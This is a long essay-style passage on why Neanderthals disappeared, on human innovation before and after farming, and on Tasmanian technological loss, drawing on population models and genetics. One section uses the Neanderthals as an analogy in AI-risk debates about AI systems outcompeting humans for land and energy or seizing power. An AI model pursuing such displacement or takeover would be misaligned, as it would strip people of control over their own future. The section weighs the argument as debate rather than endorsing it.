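If modern humans went from 1 to 99 percent of the population in the 7,000 years between 47,000 and 40,000 years ago, they needed a reproductive advantage of about 3.3 percent per generation, or 2.07 surviving children per couple instead of 2.00. If women had been giving birth every four years, shortening that interval by about seven weeks would have been enough.

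Warmer clothing, resistance to some disease, more help for mothers, or better planning of hunts could have made that much difference. Any small advantage is enough if it lasts, so we can't tell from the extinction what the advantage was.

We can't infer how large modern humans' advantage over Neanderthals was from how long the replacement took. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that modern humans spread from the Levant into Europe at about 0.4 km per year. At that speed, covering 4,000 km takes 10,000 years. Modern humans could have had a large advantage everywhere they arrived and still needed millennia to spread across the continent.

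The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow made the best-known argument of this kind in 1989. He calculated that a difference in mortality of about 2 percent could have eliminated the Neanderthals within some 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. That is much faster than in the table's 2 percent row, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing. A small difference in yearly death rates can produce a large difference in population growth. If an extra 2 percent of survivors die every year, for example, about 40 percent fewer people reach the age of 25.

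*Living on the edge* reports similar sensitivity in a later population model. Reducing the survival of the youngest children by less than 1.5 percent wiped out the simulated Neanderthals in under 2,000 years, and a reduction of 0.4 percent did so in 10,000. A disease that cut infant survival by 10 percent would have wiped out Neanderthals faster than the archaeological record suggests.

These calculations show how Neanderthals could have disappeared without a massacre or a great difference in ability. However, they rest on the assumption that Neanderthals were at a disadvantage. A shrinking population also normally has more food for each survivor, which can offset a small rise in deaths unless competitors eat the surplus.

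### A cultural lead between equal minds

Could one species have displaced the other if both were equally intelligent? Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, adapted a standard equation for competing species to find out. In simplified form, the Neanderthal population changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − (*N* + *bM*) ÷ *K*).

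Here *N* is the number of Neanderthals, *M* is the number of modern humans and *r* is how fast Neanderthals multiply when food is plentiful. *K* is the number of Neanderthals the land can support. The factor *b* measures how much one extra modern human reduces the room for Neanderthals, compared with one extra Neanderthal. A similar equation describes modern humans.

In the ordinary version, *K* is fixed. Gilpin and colleagues made it depend on culture, because better techniques let more people live off the same land. Larger populations also produce more innovations, so population and culture reinforce each other. A species living alone can then settle into either of two stable states, a small population with simple culture or a large one with rich culture. Two species with identical minds could end up in different states only because their histories differed.

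Suppose Neanderthals are in the poorer state and modern humans in the richer one, where the same land supports twice as many people. Once modern humans have filled the land, Neanderthals die out if *b* is greater than one half. If *b* is less than one half, because the two species eat different food or live in different places, both can survive. Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans with richer culture could displace a larger Neanderthal population. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, which would have left Neanderthals less time to catch up.

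Wakano and colleagues extended the model to populations spreading across a landscape, focusing on the case in which both species learn equally well. In their model, modern humans could arrive in two waves. The first, which archaeologists might easily miss, was sparse and included few skilled people. It could move in because competition between the species was weak. The cultural difference could then produce a second, denser wave.

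Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, support one part of this account. They combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two species exploited similar environments. But nobody has measured *b*, or knows how many skilled people a population needed before the land could support more people. The model also leaves out interbreeding and assumes that Neanderthals learned nothing from modern humans. It shows that a cultural lead could have been decisive without a better brain, but not that it was.

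### Replacement by luck and migration

Kolodny and Feldman's model gives neither species an advantage. Europe and the Levant have room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first, while every band in Africa is modern human. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band replaces it, regardless of species. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa.

If migration runs only out of Africa, Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because more modern humans can arrive if those in Europe die out, but nobody can replace the last Neanderthals. The descendants of a newly established modern human band have only a small chance of taking over, about 1 in 100 if Europe has room for 100 bands, but with enough arrivals, one band's descendants eventually will.

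Neanderthals also usually die out first when bands can migrate both ways, because a small population is more likely to die out by chance. If Africa has ten times as many bands and equal numbers leave each region, Neanderthals outlast modern humans only about 10 percent of the time. To have an even chance, a Neanderthal band would have to be 100 times as likely as an African band to send out migrants.

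The model also has to match how long the two species coexisted, which Kolodny and Feldman put at 12,000 years across Europe and the Levant. For the population they considered, 5,000 in bands of 50, chance alone was fast enough if a typical territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so. If the overlap was 7,000 years, a territory would have to change hands at least once every 300 years or so, which is stricter but not absurd.

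This test is easy to pass because researchers know so little about how many Neanderthals there were. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* collects estimates of the total population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. The more bands there were, the longer a replacement by chance would have taken.

The early failures of modern humans in Europe and the Levant fit this account. Under pure chance, modern humans could become fairly common and then decline again, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. But a few failed settlements are weaker evidence for chance than such a decline would be, because small pioneering groups, like new copies of a useful mutation, often die out even when they have an advantage.

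Kolodny and Feldman argue that in such small populations chance would have outweighed a fitness advantage of 0.01 percent, and perhaps even one of 1 percent where only hundreds or thousands of individuals were competing. They don't claim that the two species were equally fit. Neanderthals could have been slightly better adapted to Europe and still have disappeared.

The certainty of the result comes largely from the assumption that only modern humans were joined by migrants from Africa. That may be realistic, as archaeologists have found no sign of Neanderthals in Africa. But it doesn't explain why Africa had so many more people. They may have had a larger habitable area, better techniques or better brains.

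### Too few to survive

Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues tested this in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They gave the simulated Neanderthals the birth rates, death rates and genetic weaknesses of modern humans. They simulated populations that began with 50 to 5,000 individuals, for up to 10,000 years.

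In simulations, inbreeding alone endangered only populations that started with 50 individuals. Even if all Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of that size, inbreeding would have had to wipe out every band, and it wiped out a single band in as few as one simulation in ten.

The Allee effect was much more dangerous. In a thinly spread population, people have trouble finding mates, hunting partners or help with their children, so each person has fewer surviving offspring. Vaesen and colleagues modelled only the effect on breeding, with the formula

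share of women giving birth each year = 0.33 × *N* ÷ (*N* + *A*),

where *N* is the size of the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. With no Allee effect, women give birth every three years. In a population of 1,000, extinction was certain in the simulations when *A* reached 301, which lengthens the interval to four years. Intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the required change is not extreme.

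But nobody has measured *A* in Neanderthals or any other human population. Some hunter-gatherers also have long birth intervals, and their populations evidently survived, which counts against the argument. Whether a population with four-year birth intervals dies out depends on how many of its children die.

The timing is a bigger problem. Genetic estimates put the effective size of the Neanderthal population (the size of an idealized population in which genes would drift equally fast) at under 4,000 for most of their history, yet Neanderthals lasted more than 300,000 years and then vanished soon after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive for a long time by luck. They also suggest that modern humans may have hastened the extinction just by settling between Neanderthal bands and isolating them from one another. This would explain the timing,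 but it makes the arrival of modern humans part of the cause again.

### When a model needs competition

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) reached a different conclusion from a more detailed simulation, in which Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moved across a map of Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. Timmermann ran it with and without climate shifts, interbreeding and competition, and compared the results with fossil, archaeological and genetic evidence. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction.

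Timmermann's result contradicts Kolodny and Feldman less than it seems to. They asked whether modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals by chance in the available time. Timmermann also tried to match where and when the replacement happened, which is harder. But he had to choose many more model settings, and with different ones he might have matched the record without giving modern humans an advantage. His result also doesn't show that the advantage was cognitive. His institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, mentions better hunting, resistance to pathogens and higher fertility as possible advantages.

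Later simulations also suggest that climate alone was not enough to cause the extinction. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* models individual bands in Ice Age Europe. In this model, climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming modern human population grew large. Judging by the paper's figures, Neanderthals died out in at least 82 percent of the runs. In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed the same or grew even as their numbers fell.

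*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* reports that specialists now favour demography as the main explanation. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, object that demography can't explain an extinction independently of competition and environment. They have a point, since attributing the extinction to a small population leaves open why the population was small, and competitors may have been one of the reasons.

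### The DNA of the last Neanderthals

Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains of Siberia lived in small, isolated groups, and some had closely related parents. For years, theirs were among the few well-preserved Neanderthal genomes, so it was easy to imagine that the whole species lived in small, inbred groups.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 later Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France. They found no signs of the mating between close relatives seen in Neanderthals from the Altai, which suggests larger or better-connected groups. Harmful mutations had not built up over time. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says this population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*).

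Harmful mutations could still have been a constant burden. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding had left Neanderthals at least 40 percent less fit than modern humans. But if Neanderthals had lived with that burden for a very long time, it can't by itself explain why they disappeared when they did.

Fotiadou and colleagues found signs of an earlier crisis. They compared ten new mitochondrial sequences with 49 older ones and concluded that nearly all late European Neanderthals belonged to one maternal lineage, which began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. Other groups had probably died out during a cold period. The survivors' descendants then spread across Europe, from Spain to the Caucasus.

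In Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*, Cosimo Posth, who worked on the study, says this low diversity may have made Neanderthals less able to survive later disruptions. This is compatible with the Belgian evidence, because people who descend from a few survivors remain genetically similar for a long time, even if they never have children with their cousins. But mitochondrial DNA passes only through the female line, so it gives a rough estimate of how many Neanderthals there were.

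Neanderthals had survived a severe glacial period and recolonized much of Europe, which counts against the idea that they were simply fading away. Wakano and colleagues mention evidence that Neanderthal numbers in Germany peaked just before modern humans arrived. Modern humans probably contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, since the arrival of a competitor is the most obvious difference between that final crisis and the one they had survived.

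### Absorbed rather than beaten?

Living people outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals have descendants today. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* proposes that Neanderthals could have disappeared because small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined their communities and interbred with them. If newly arrived modern humans make up 1 percent of the parents in every generation, Neanderthal ancestry falls from 100 percent to 1 percent in about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. Neither species needs an advantage for this to happen, as long as modern humans keep arriving.

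Dilution should have left modern human genes in the last Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for recent gene flow from modern humans into Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found none, although modern humans had been in the wider region for some time. Dilution therefore doesn't explain why the Neanderthals in Belgium and France disappeared, though communities elsewhere may have absorbed immigrants.

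Living people carry only a small share of Neanderthal DNA. In simulations that Wakano and colleagues describe, even occasional interbreeding at the front of an expanding population leaves the newcomers with a lot of local ancestry, so the researchers who ran the simulations inferred that something had limited interbreeding. The two groups may have avoided each other, or children with a parent from each group may have been less healthy or less fertile. Neanderthals as a species have living descendants, but most of their communities probably left few or none.

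### The Neanderthals in arguments about AI

Writers on AI risk use the Neanderthals as a precedent for AI displacing humans. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs would have good reason to attack humanity, because war uses up resources, the weaker side fights back, and AIs might not all be on the same side. A critic replied that the same was true of modern humans and Neanderthals. No one was in charge of *Homo sapiens*, modern humans often fought one another, and Neanderthals had good reason to resist. They still went extinct, in the critic's view largely because of what modern humans did. AIs might likewise compete with people for land and energy, and their numbers might be larger and grow faster.

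In his reply, Barnett accepts that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition or violence when it lives beside a more intelligent one, but he rejects the claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. One extinction can show that this sometimes happens, which is enough to make AI look risky, but it can't show that it happens by default. Barnett also thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. He suggests that humanity's best hope of long-term survival may be to merge with AIs, much as Neanderthals partly survived by interbreeding with modern humans.

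He is right about the evidence on intelligence, but the critic's argument doesn't depend on it. A population that grows a few percent faster per generation can displace another even if it is no smarter. The comparison would still be worrying if AIs multiplied faster than people and needed the same resources, but it depends on that competition. Neanderthals and modern humans lived off much the same animals and plants, whereas people and AIs would overlap mainly in their use of land, energy and materials.

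Interbreeding offers only limited comfort. In passing on their genes, the Neanderthals did surprisingly well, since 2 percent of the DNA of billions of people adds up to far more Neanderthal DNA than existed when Neanderthals were alive. But their communities and languages are gone, and most people who worry about extinction want more to survive than 2 percent of their genome. AIs also can't interbreed with people, so merging with them would mean something quite different, such as connecting brains to computers.

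Another participant in these debates imagined that scientists had revived the Neanderthals, made them smarter and stronger than us, and given them a place in our society. The participant doubted that the Neanderthals would choose to wipe us out, even if they could defeat everyone else, and wanted a specific account of why they would. A respondent replied that taking over the world is different from killing everyone in it. The respondent thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely, but that extinction was unlikely even if one happened.

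The Neanderthal case can't settle that disagreement, because nobody seized power over the Neanderthals. If modern humans had an advantage of 3.3 percent per generation, a band would have noticed little change in a lifetime, and the replacement would have taken 280 generations. That would have been enough time for Neanderthals to copy a useful technique, move elsewhere or join the newcomers. The rivals of an AI project with a decisive advantage might have only months to respond.

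By the same arithmetic, if the number of AIs doubled every month while the number of people stayed the same, AIs would go from equaling people in number to outnumbering them 99 to 1 in less than seven months. But the monthly doubling is an assumption about computers and factories, and the Neanderthals' disappearance provides no evidence for it.

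## Innovation by modern humans before and after farming

The people who lived at Jebel Irhoud about 300,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours. *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all the time since then. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago and covers about 4 percent of our species' history, while industry covers about 0.1 percent.

Following a single species through time avoids most of the problems of comparing different species. The brain still changed somewhat, since braincases kept getting rounder until about 35,000 years ago and the wiring inside may have changed too. But most of the increase in technology came after that date.

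### Inventions that came and went

Innovation was slow at first. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, about 300,000 years ago, people collected red and black minerals, probably for pigment, and made tools from obsidian that came from tens of kilometres away. At Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, people used ochre, a reddish iron-rich mineral, about 164,000 years ago. They may already have been heating silcrete, a stone that flakes more cleanly after slow heating, but the evidence for regular heat treatment is only about 72,000 years old.

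Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people mixed ochre paint in abalone shells about 100,000 years ago. People there later engraved crosshatched lines on ochre, wore shell beads and sharpened bone into points, all more than 70,000 years ago. Barbed bone points from Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, may be about 90,000 years old, although some archaeologists doubt the date.

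Beads are better evidence of symbol use than ochre is. People also mix ochre into glue and use it as sunscreen, so a lump of it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was painting.

Two South African industries (sets of tools made to shared designs) look especially advanced. Still Bay toolmakers produced thin, leaf-shaped points and finished some by pressing off tiny flakes instead of striking them off. Howiesons Poort toolmakers made small blades with one blunted edge, which they glued to handles and may have used as arrow tips. People of that period also engraved patterns on ostrich eggshells at Diepkloof rock shelter. According to a widely used set of dates from 2008, the Still Bay lasted from about 72,000 to 71,000 years ago and the Howiesons Poort from about 65,000 to 60,000. A second team got much older and longer ranges at Diepkloof, so the length of the gap between the two industries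 is uncertain.

After both industries ended, people in the region mostly made plainer tools, and engravings and beads became scarce for thousands of years. If a new mental ability had produced these industries, their makers' descendants would probably have kept it. They more likely lost the techniques, perhaps because populations shrank or moved.

### Klein's late mutation

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that people looked modern long before they behaved like modern people. In his view, modern behavior began only about 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments, carefully shaped bone tools and efficient fishing became common. He treated most earlier examples as rare, doubtful or badly dated. To explain the change, he proposed that a mutation around that time reorganized the brain and perhaps made fully modern language possible.

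If Klein were right, he would have found a real case of the small genetic addition that Yudkowsky's argument requires. One change in the brain's wiring, with no change in its size, would have made possible everything from cave painting to spacecraft. But fossils could neither confirm nor refute such a change.

Timing is a problem for Klein's proposed mutation. By the formula Yudkowsky used, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage takes some 46,000 years to spread through a population of 10,000. If it had appeared 50,000 years ago, it would only recently have finished spreading. An enormous advantage of 10 percent shortens this to about 4,600 years, but that assumes people mixed freely. The ancestors of some southern African groups had separated from other people well over 100,000 years ago, and their descendants have language and art like everyone else. The mutation would therefore have had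 to reach them through later contact. Klein could answer that its first carriers made the early art and that everyone else acquired the mutation later.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks gave the best-known reply in their 2000 paper "The revolution that wasn't". They traced blades, stone points, pigment, fishing and long-distance transport of materials through the African record and found that these appeared at different times, some nearly 300,000 years ago. The apparent revolution in Europe was largely the arrival of people who had developed their way of life elsewhere.

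Their gradual account doesn't easily explain the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, because a steady accumulation shouldn't go backwards. In more recent mosaic accounts, such as a 2023 review by Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will, scattered African populations gained and lost different practices at different times. This seems to me to fit the archaeological evidence best. Klein was still right that the record changes after about 50,000 years ago, when ornaments and specialized tools become more common and more lasting. But larger populations or better contact between groups can make inventions last longer, without any mutation.

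### The rise and fall of *FOXP2*

For a few years, geneticists seemed to have found the kind of gene Klein needed. In 2001, they identified a mutation in a gene called *FOXP2* in a family in which fifteen people across three generations struggled to produce and understand language and to make the fast, coordinated movements of speech. The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids. Two studies in 2002 found signs of recent selection on the gene, which one of them dated to the last 200,000 years.

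The first problem was that Neanderthal DNA has the same two changes, so they were probably already present in the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, at least 400,000 years ago. Researchers then tried to defend the recent date by proposing that selection had acted on a nearby stretch of DNA that regulates the gene.

Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, rechecked the whole gene in hundreds of genomes. The main test detects an excess of rare variants. When a useful mutation spreads quickly, it carries one version of the surrounding DNA with it, and the new variants that arise afterwards are mostly rare. One of the original studies had used only 20 people, most of them not African. When Atkinson and colleagues pooled people in similar proportions, they got the same signal of selection. When they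 tested Africans and Eurasians separately, the signal disappeared. A few Africans in a mostly Eurasian sample bring many variants that no one else in the sample has, so these variants look rare even without selection.

Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, accepts this result, although he helped discover the gene and worked on one of the 2002 studies. He notes that the gene still matters for speech. Mice engineered to carry the two human changes have altered plasticity in some brain circuits. The region around *FOXP2* is also one of the largest in the human genome with almost no Neanderthal DNA, and nobody yet knows why. The two protein changes may have helped our distant ancestors speak, but they can't explain a difference between people who lived 100,000 years ago and those who lived 40,000 years ago, because both groups had them.

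### Three speeds of growth

Beads and blades show when people invented things, but not how much difference the inventions made. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to measure their effect by estimating total world production since two million BC. Until the last few centuries, most people lived close to subsistence, so population can serve as a rough estimate of production.

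He described the whole history as three modes of growth. Within each mode, production doubles at a constant pace, and a faster mode eventually outgrows the slower one. To combine the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, he used the formula

total output = (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, the two modes add up. When *a* is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the change between them is sharp. When *a* is near zero, the change is very slow. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming in return.

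The table gives his doubling times for this formula and for a plain sum of exponentials. The speed-ups are calculated from them.

| Mode | Doubling time, combined formula | Speed-up | Doubling time, plain sum | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 230,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 15 years | 57 times |

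The plain sum also needs an extra mode between farming and industry, a mode that Hanson finds hard to interpret, with a doubling time of 58 years. The formula predicts that the world economy will double every 6.3 years once the slow change to industry is complete. The economy has never sustained that rate, and its actual doubling time when he wrote was about 15 years.

Hanson's foraging figure rests on only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at around 750,000 BC. Those two numbers imply a doubling about every 221,000 years, almost exactly the fitted value. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether growth changed pace 600,000 or 50,000 years ago. The foraging mode also starts long before our species, so the fit has no separate growth mode for humans with modern brains.

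In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that if the change to farming was about as smooth as the change to industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, without a separate revolution 50,000 years ago. He cited McBrearty and Brooks's work as support, along with a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. This evidence counts against a sudden revolution, but it consists of first appearances, which don't show how fast populations were growing. The industries that ended in South Africa also don't fit a smooth acceleration.

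Others read the same history as one continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. A curve in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before reaches infinity at a definite date. Hanson's best fit of this kind reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his three modes. In reality, doublings stopped getting shorter after about 1975. Still, a smooth acceleration followed by a slowdown is a reasonable alternative to separate modes, and it would mean that farming and industry were less distinct than they appear in the table. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled the series himself doubted that sophisticated mathematics adds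 much to verbal argument when the data are so bad.

The data support a forecast even more weakly. Hanson applied three past speed-ups to the industrial mode and got a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. One of those speed-ups runs from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the growth of human foraging. In the 1998 version, revised in May 2000, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. By December 2000, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might.

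By any plausible estimate, farming populations grew far faster than foraging ones over the long run, and industrial economies have grown faster still.

No known improvement in brains came with either speed-up. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes began to farm independently, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of New Guineans had separated from those of Near Eastern farmers some 50,000 years ago. A single new mutation could hardly have spread to all these places before farming began there. Either these populations evolved the necessary ability separately, or they inherited it from common ancestors at least 50,000 years ago and did not use it for farming for about 40,000 years. The second explanation is much more plausible, and the warmer, steadier climate after the ice age is a good candidate for the missing condition.

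### Smaller brains, perhaps

Human brains seem to have shrunk in the age of farming, if they changed at all. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected 985 skull volumes from the last ten million years and looked for dates when the trend changed. They found faster growth from about 2.1 million years ago, slower growth from about 1.5 million years ago, and a sudden fall about 3,000 years ago that was some 50 times as fast as the earlier growth.

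They draw a comparison with ant colonies and suggest that people in large societies could get by with smaller brains because they stored knowledge outside their heads and made decisions in groups. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decrease in brain size. They cite an estimate that the average loss of 5 kg in body weight would account for about 22 ml of it.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, pointed out that 578 of the skulls came from the last 100 years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most. Many of the recent skulls belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who did not live in the kind of society that was supposed to have shrunk the brain. They averaged the skulls of modern humans within each century, so that a century with hundreds of skulls counted no more than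 one with a single skull. Villmoare and Grabowski found no fall in brain size 3,000 years ago or at any other time, and concluded that it had been remarkably stable for 300,000 years.

In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues conceded that their sample was lopsided but objected that averaging by century gives one odd skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They replaced some of the recent skulls, added more from the neglected period and compared averages directly. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last ice age had an average volume of 1,458 ml. Using several collections of recent skulls for comparison, they found a reduction of 100–150 ml. They also listed 19 studies over about 90 years that reported a decrease, by 8.5 percent on average.

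The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, whether brains shrank and when. In their reply, DeSilva and colleagues make a good case that living people have smaller brains than people did in the ice age. Villmoare and Grabowski did not detect a decline, but this is weak evidence against one, since with so few early skulls they could easily have missed it. Their criticism of the date is strong, however. DeSilva and colleagues answer it by comparing skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago, but the two groups would differ even if the decline had happened 8,000 years ago.

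Ian Tattersall thinks modern people process information in a new way, by breaking the world into mental symbols and recombining them. He finds it counterintuitive that brains shrank after this began. It would be less surprising under the reasoning in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, in which a better algorithm leads to a smaller brain if extra thinking has sharply diminishing returns. However, people were making beads and engravings tens of thousands of years before the proposed fall in brain size, so a link between symbolic thinking and smaller brains would need an explanation for the delay.

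Whoever is right, technology has advanced fastest during a period when human brains were no bigger than before and may have been about a tenth smaller.

### Selection after the invention of farming

Genetic changes could have made people better at farming, planning or arithmetic without changing skull volume. In a 2009 book, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argued that human evolution sped up with farming, because larger populations produce more mutations and new ways of living favour different mutations. If so, comparing people before and after farming doesn't hold the brain constant.

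Ancient DNA now supports the claim that selection continued. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and mixing would explain. At 479 places in the genome, they put the probability of selection above 99 percent. The favoured variants typically had an advantage of a little under 1 percent per generation.

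Akbari and colleagues also added up the variants that predict cognitive test scores today and found that the predicted score had risen. They describe the shifts in such combinations of variants as about one standard deviation of modern variation. This is the shift in the prediction, and the implied shift in actual scores is smaller. If the variants accounted for 10 percent of the variance in people's scores, for example, a shift of one standard deviation in the prediction would mean about 0.32 standard deviations in the scores (the square root of 0.1), or about five IQ points. Even that assumes the variants had the same effects in a Bronze Age village as in a modern country with schools. Akbari and colleagues warn that the effects were estimated in industrialized societies and that it is unclear what made these variants useful in the past.

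The most strongly selected variants contribute more than five times as much to blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants do. The researchers detected no such excess for mental and behavioural traits. Many tiny shifts in the same direction could still have raised the predicted scores, but selection seems to have acted much more on disease than on thinking.

Selection of this strength can change a population greatly over 10,000 years but has little effect over 200. A variant with an advantage of 0.86 percent, the median that Akbari and colleagues report, could go from 10 percent of a population to about 77 percent in 400 generations. In the eight generations between 1700 and 1900, it would go from 50 percent to about 52 percent. Selection might therefore have contributed to the growth of farming societies over thousands of years, but industrialization happened too quickly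 for selection to have contributed much. The study covers only West Eurasia, so it doesn't show whether farmers in China or Mexico changed in the same way.

At Hanson's foraging rate, production would have grown only about two and a half times between the people of Jebel Irhoud and the first farmers. People had brains of modern size throughout that period, and braincases of modern shape for roughly its last 23,000 years, but this was not enough for fast growth. They also needed something else, such as a larger population, a better climate or the right earlier inventions. Once they had it, growth sped up more than a hundredfold without any comparable change in the brain.

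That leaves open whether a modern brain was necessary. Some ants with brains smaller than a grain of sand grow fungus for food, but their farming evolved over millions of years, whereas people worked out theirs in a few thousand. Neanderthals would have been the best test, but they died out nearly 30,000 years before the start of the climate in which people first farmed.

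## Population size and the loss of technology

Tasmania is the standard test case for whether modern humans lose techniques when they lose contact with other people. Its first inhabitants walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising water flooded the land they had crossed and left a strait about 200 km wide. The Tasmanians then lived without outside contact for about 10,000 years, until European explorers arrived.

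### What the Tasmanians stopped making

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians lost much of their technology during this isolation. By his count, they had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. The men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs, while people across the strait also had spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. To keep warm, Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bodies, whereas their neighbours in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

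Bone tools provide the best evidence that the Tasmanians gave up technology they once had. Their ancestors were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

Fish bones disappear too, about 3,800 years ago, although fish had apparently once supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. But their ancestors may never have fished much. The archaeologist Bassett suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, because the fish were of the sizes and kinds that seals eat. Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the later layers but fish bones don't. *The empirical case against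 the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) also mentions historical records suggesting that some Tasmanians still ate fish when Europeans arrived.

Collard and colleagues also object to Henrich's comparison with the mainland. He wrote that mainlanders had hundreds of additional tools, but this figure came from a guess at the combined total for several peoples. Researchers have counted the food-getting tools of five Aboriginal peoples in the same way, along with the parts in those tools.

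| People | Home | Tools | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | Mainland | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | Mainland | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | Island | 13 | 32 |
| Tiwi | Islands | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | Island | 11 | 15 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. That is fair for the number of tools, but the two mainland peoples, the Arrernte and Pitapita, had about three and four times as many tool parts as the Tasmanians. All three island peoples also score below both mainland peoples, as Henrich would expect. But five cases can't establish much, and the Arrernte and Pitapita lived in dry country, where people may have needed different tools.

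### Why a smaller population might lose skills

Henrich's explanation starts from people's preference for learning from the best. Suppose everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best maker of nets. Nearly all of them end up worse. A few may end up better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of these. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest one is likely to be. Average skill then changes in each generation by

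change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here *N* is the number of people learning from one another. The typical copy falls short of the original by *α*, while *β* measures how widely copies vary. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the distribution Henrich chose for the copies, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Skill rises only if *N* is larger than a critical population,

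*N** = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. After leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different skills, he put *N* at 800 to 1,000. The table compares 800 learners with 4,000 learners, the second figure representing a larger connected population before the flood. It uses a *β* of 1, and the values of *α* are only illustrative.

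| Skill | *α* | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | 5 | About 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Hard to copy | 8 | About 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

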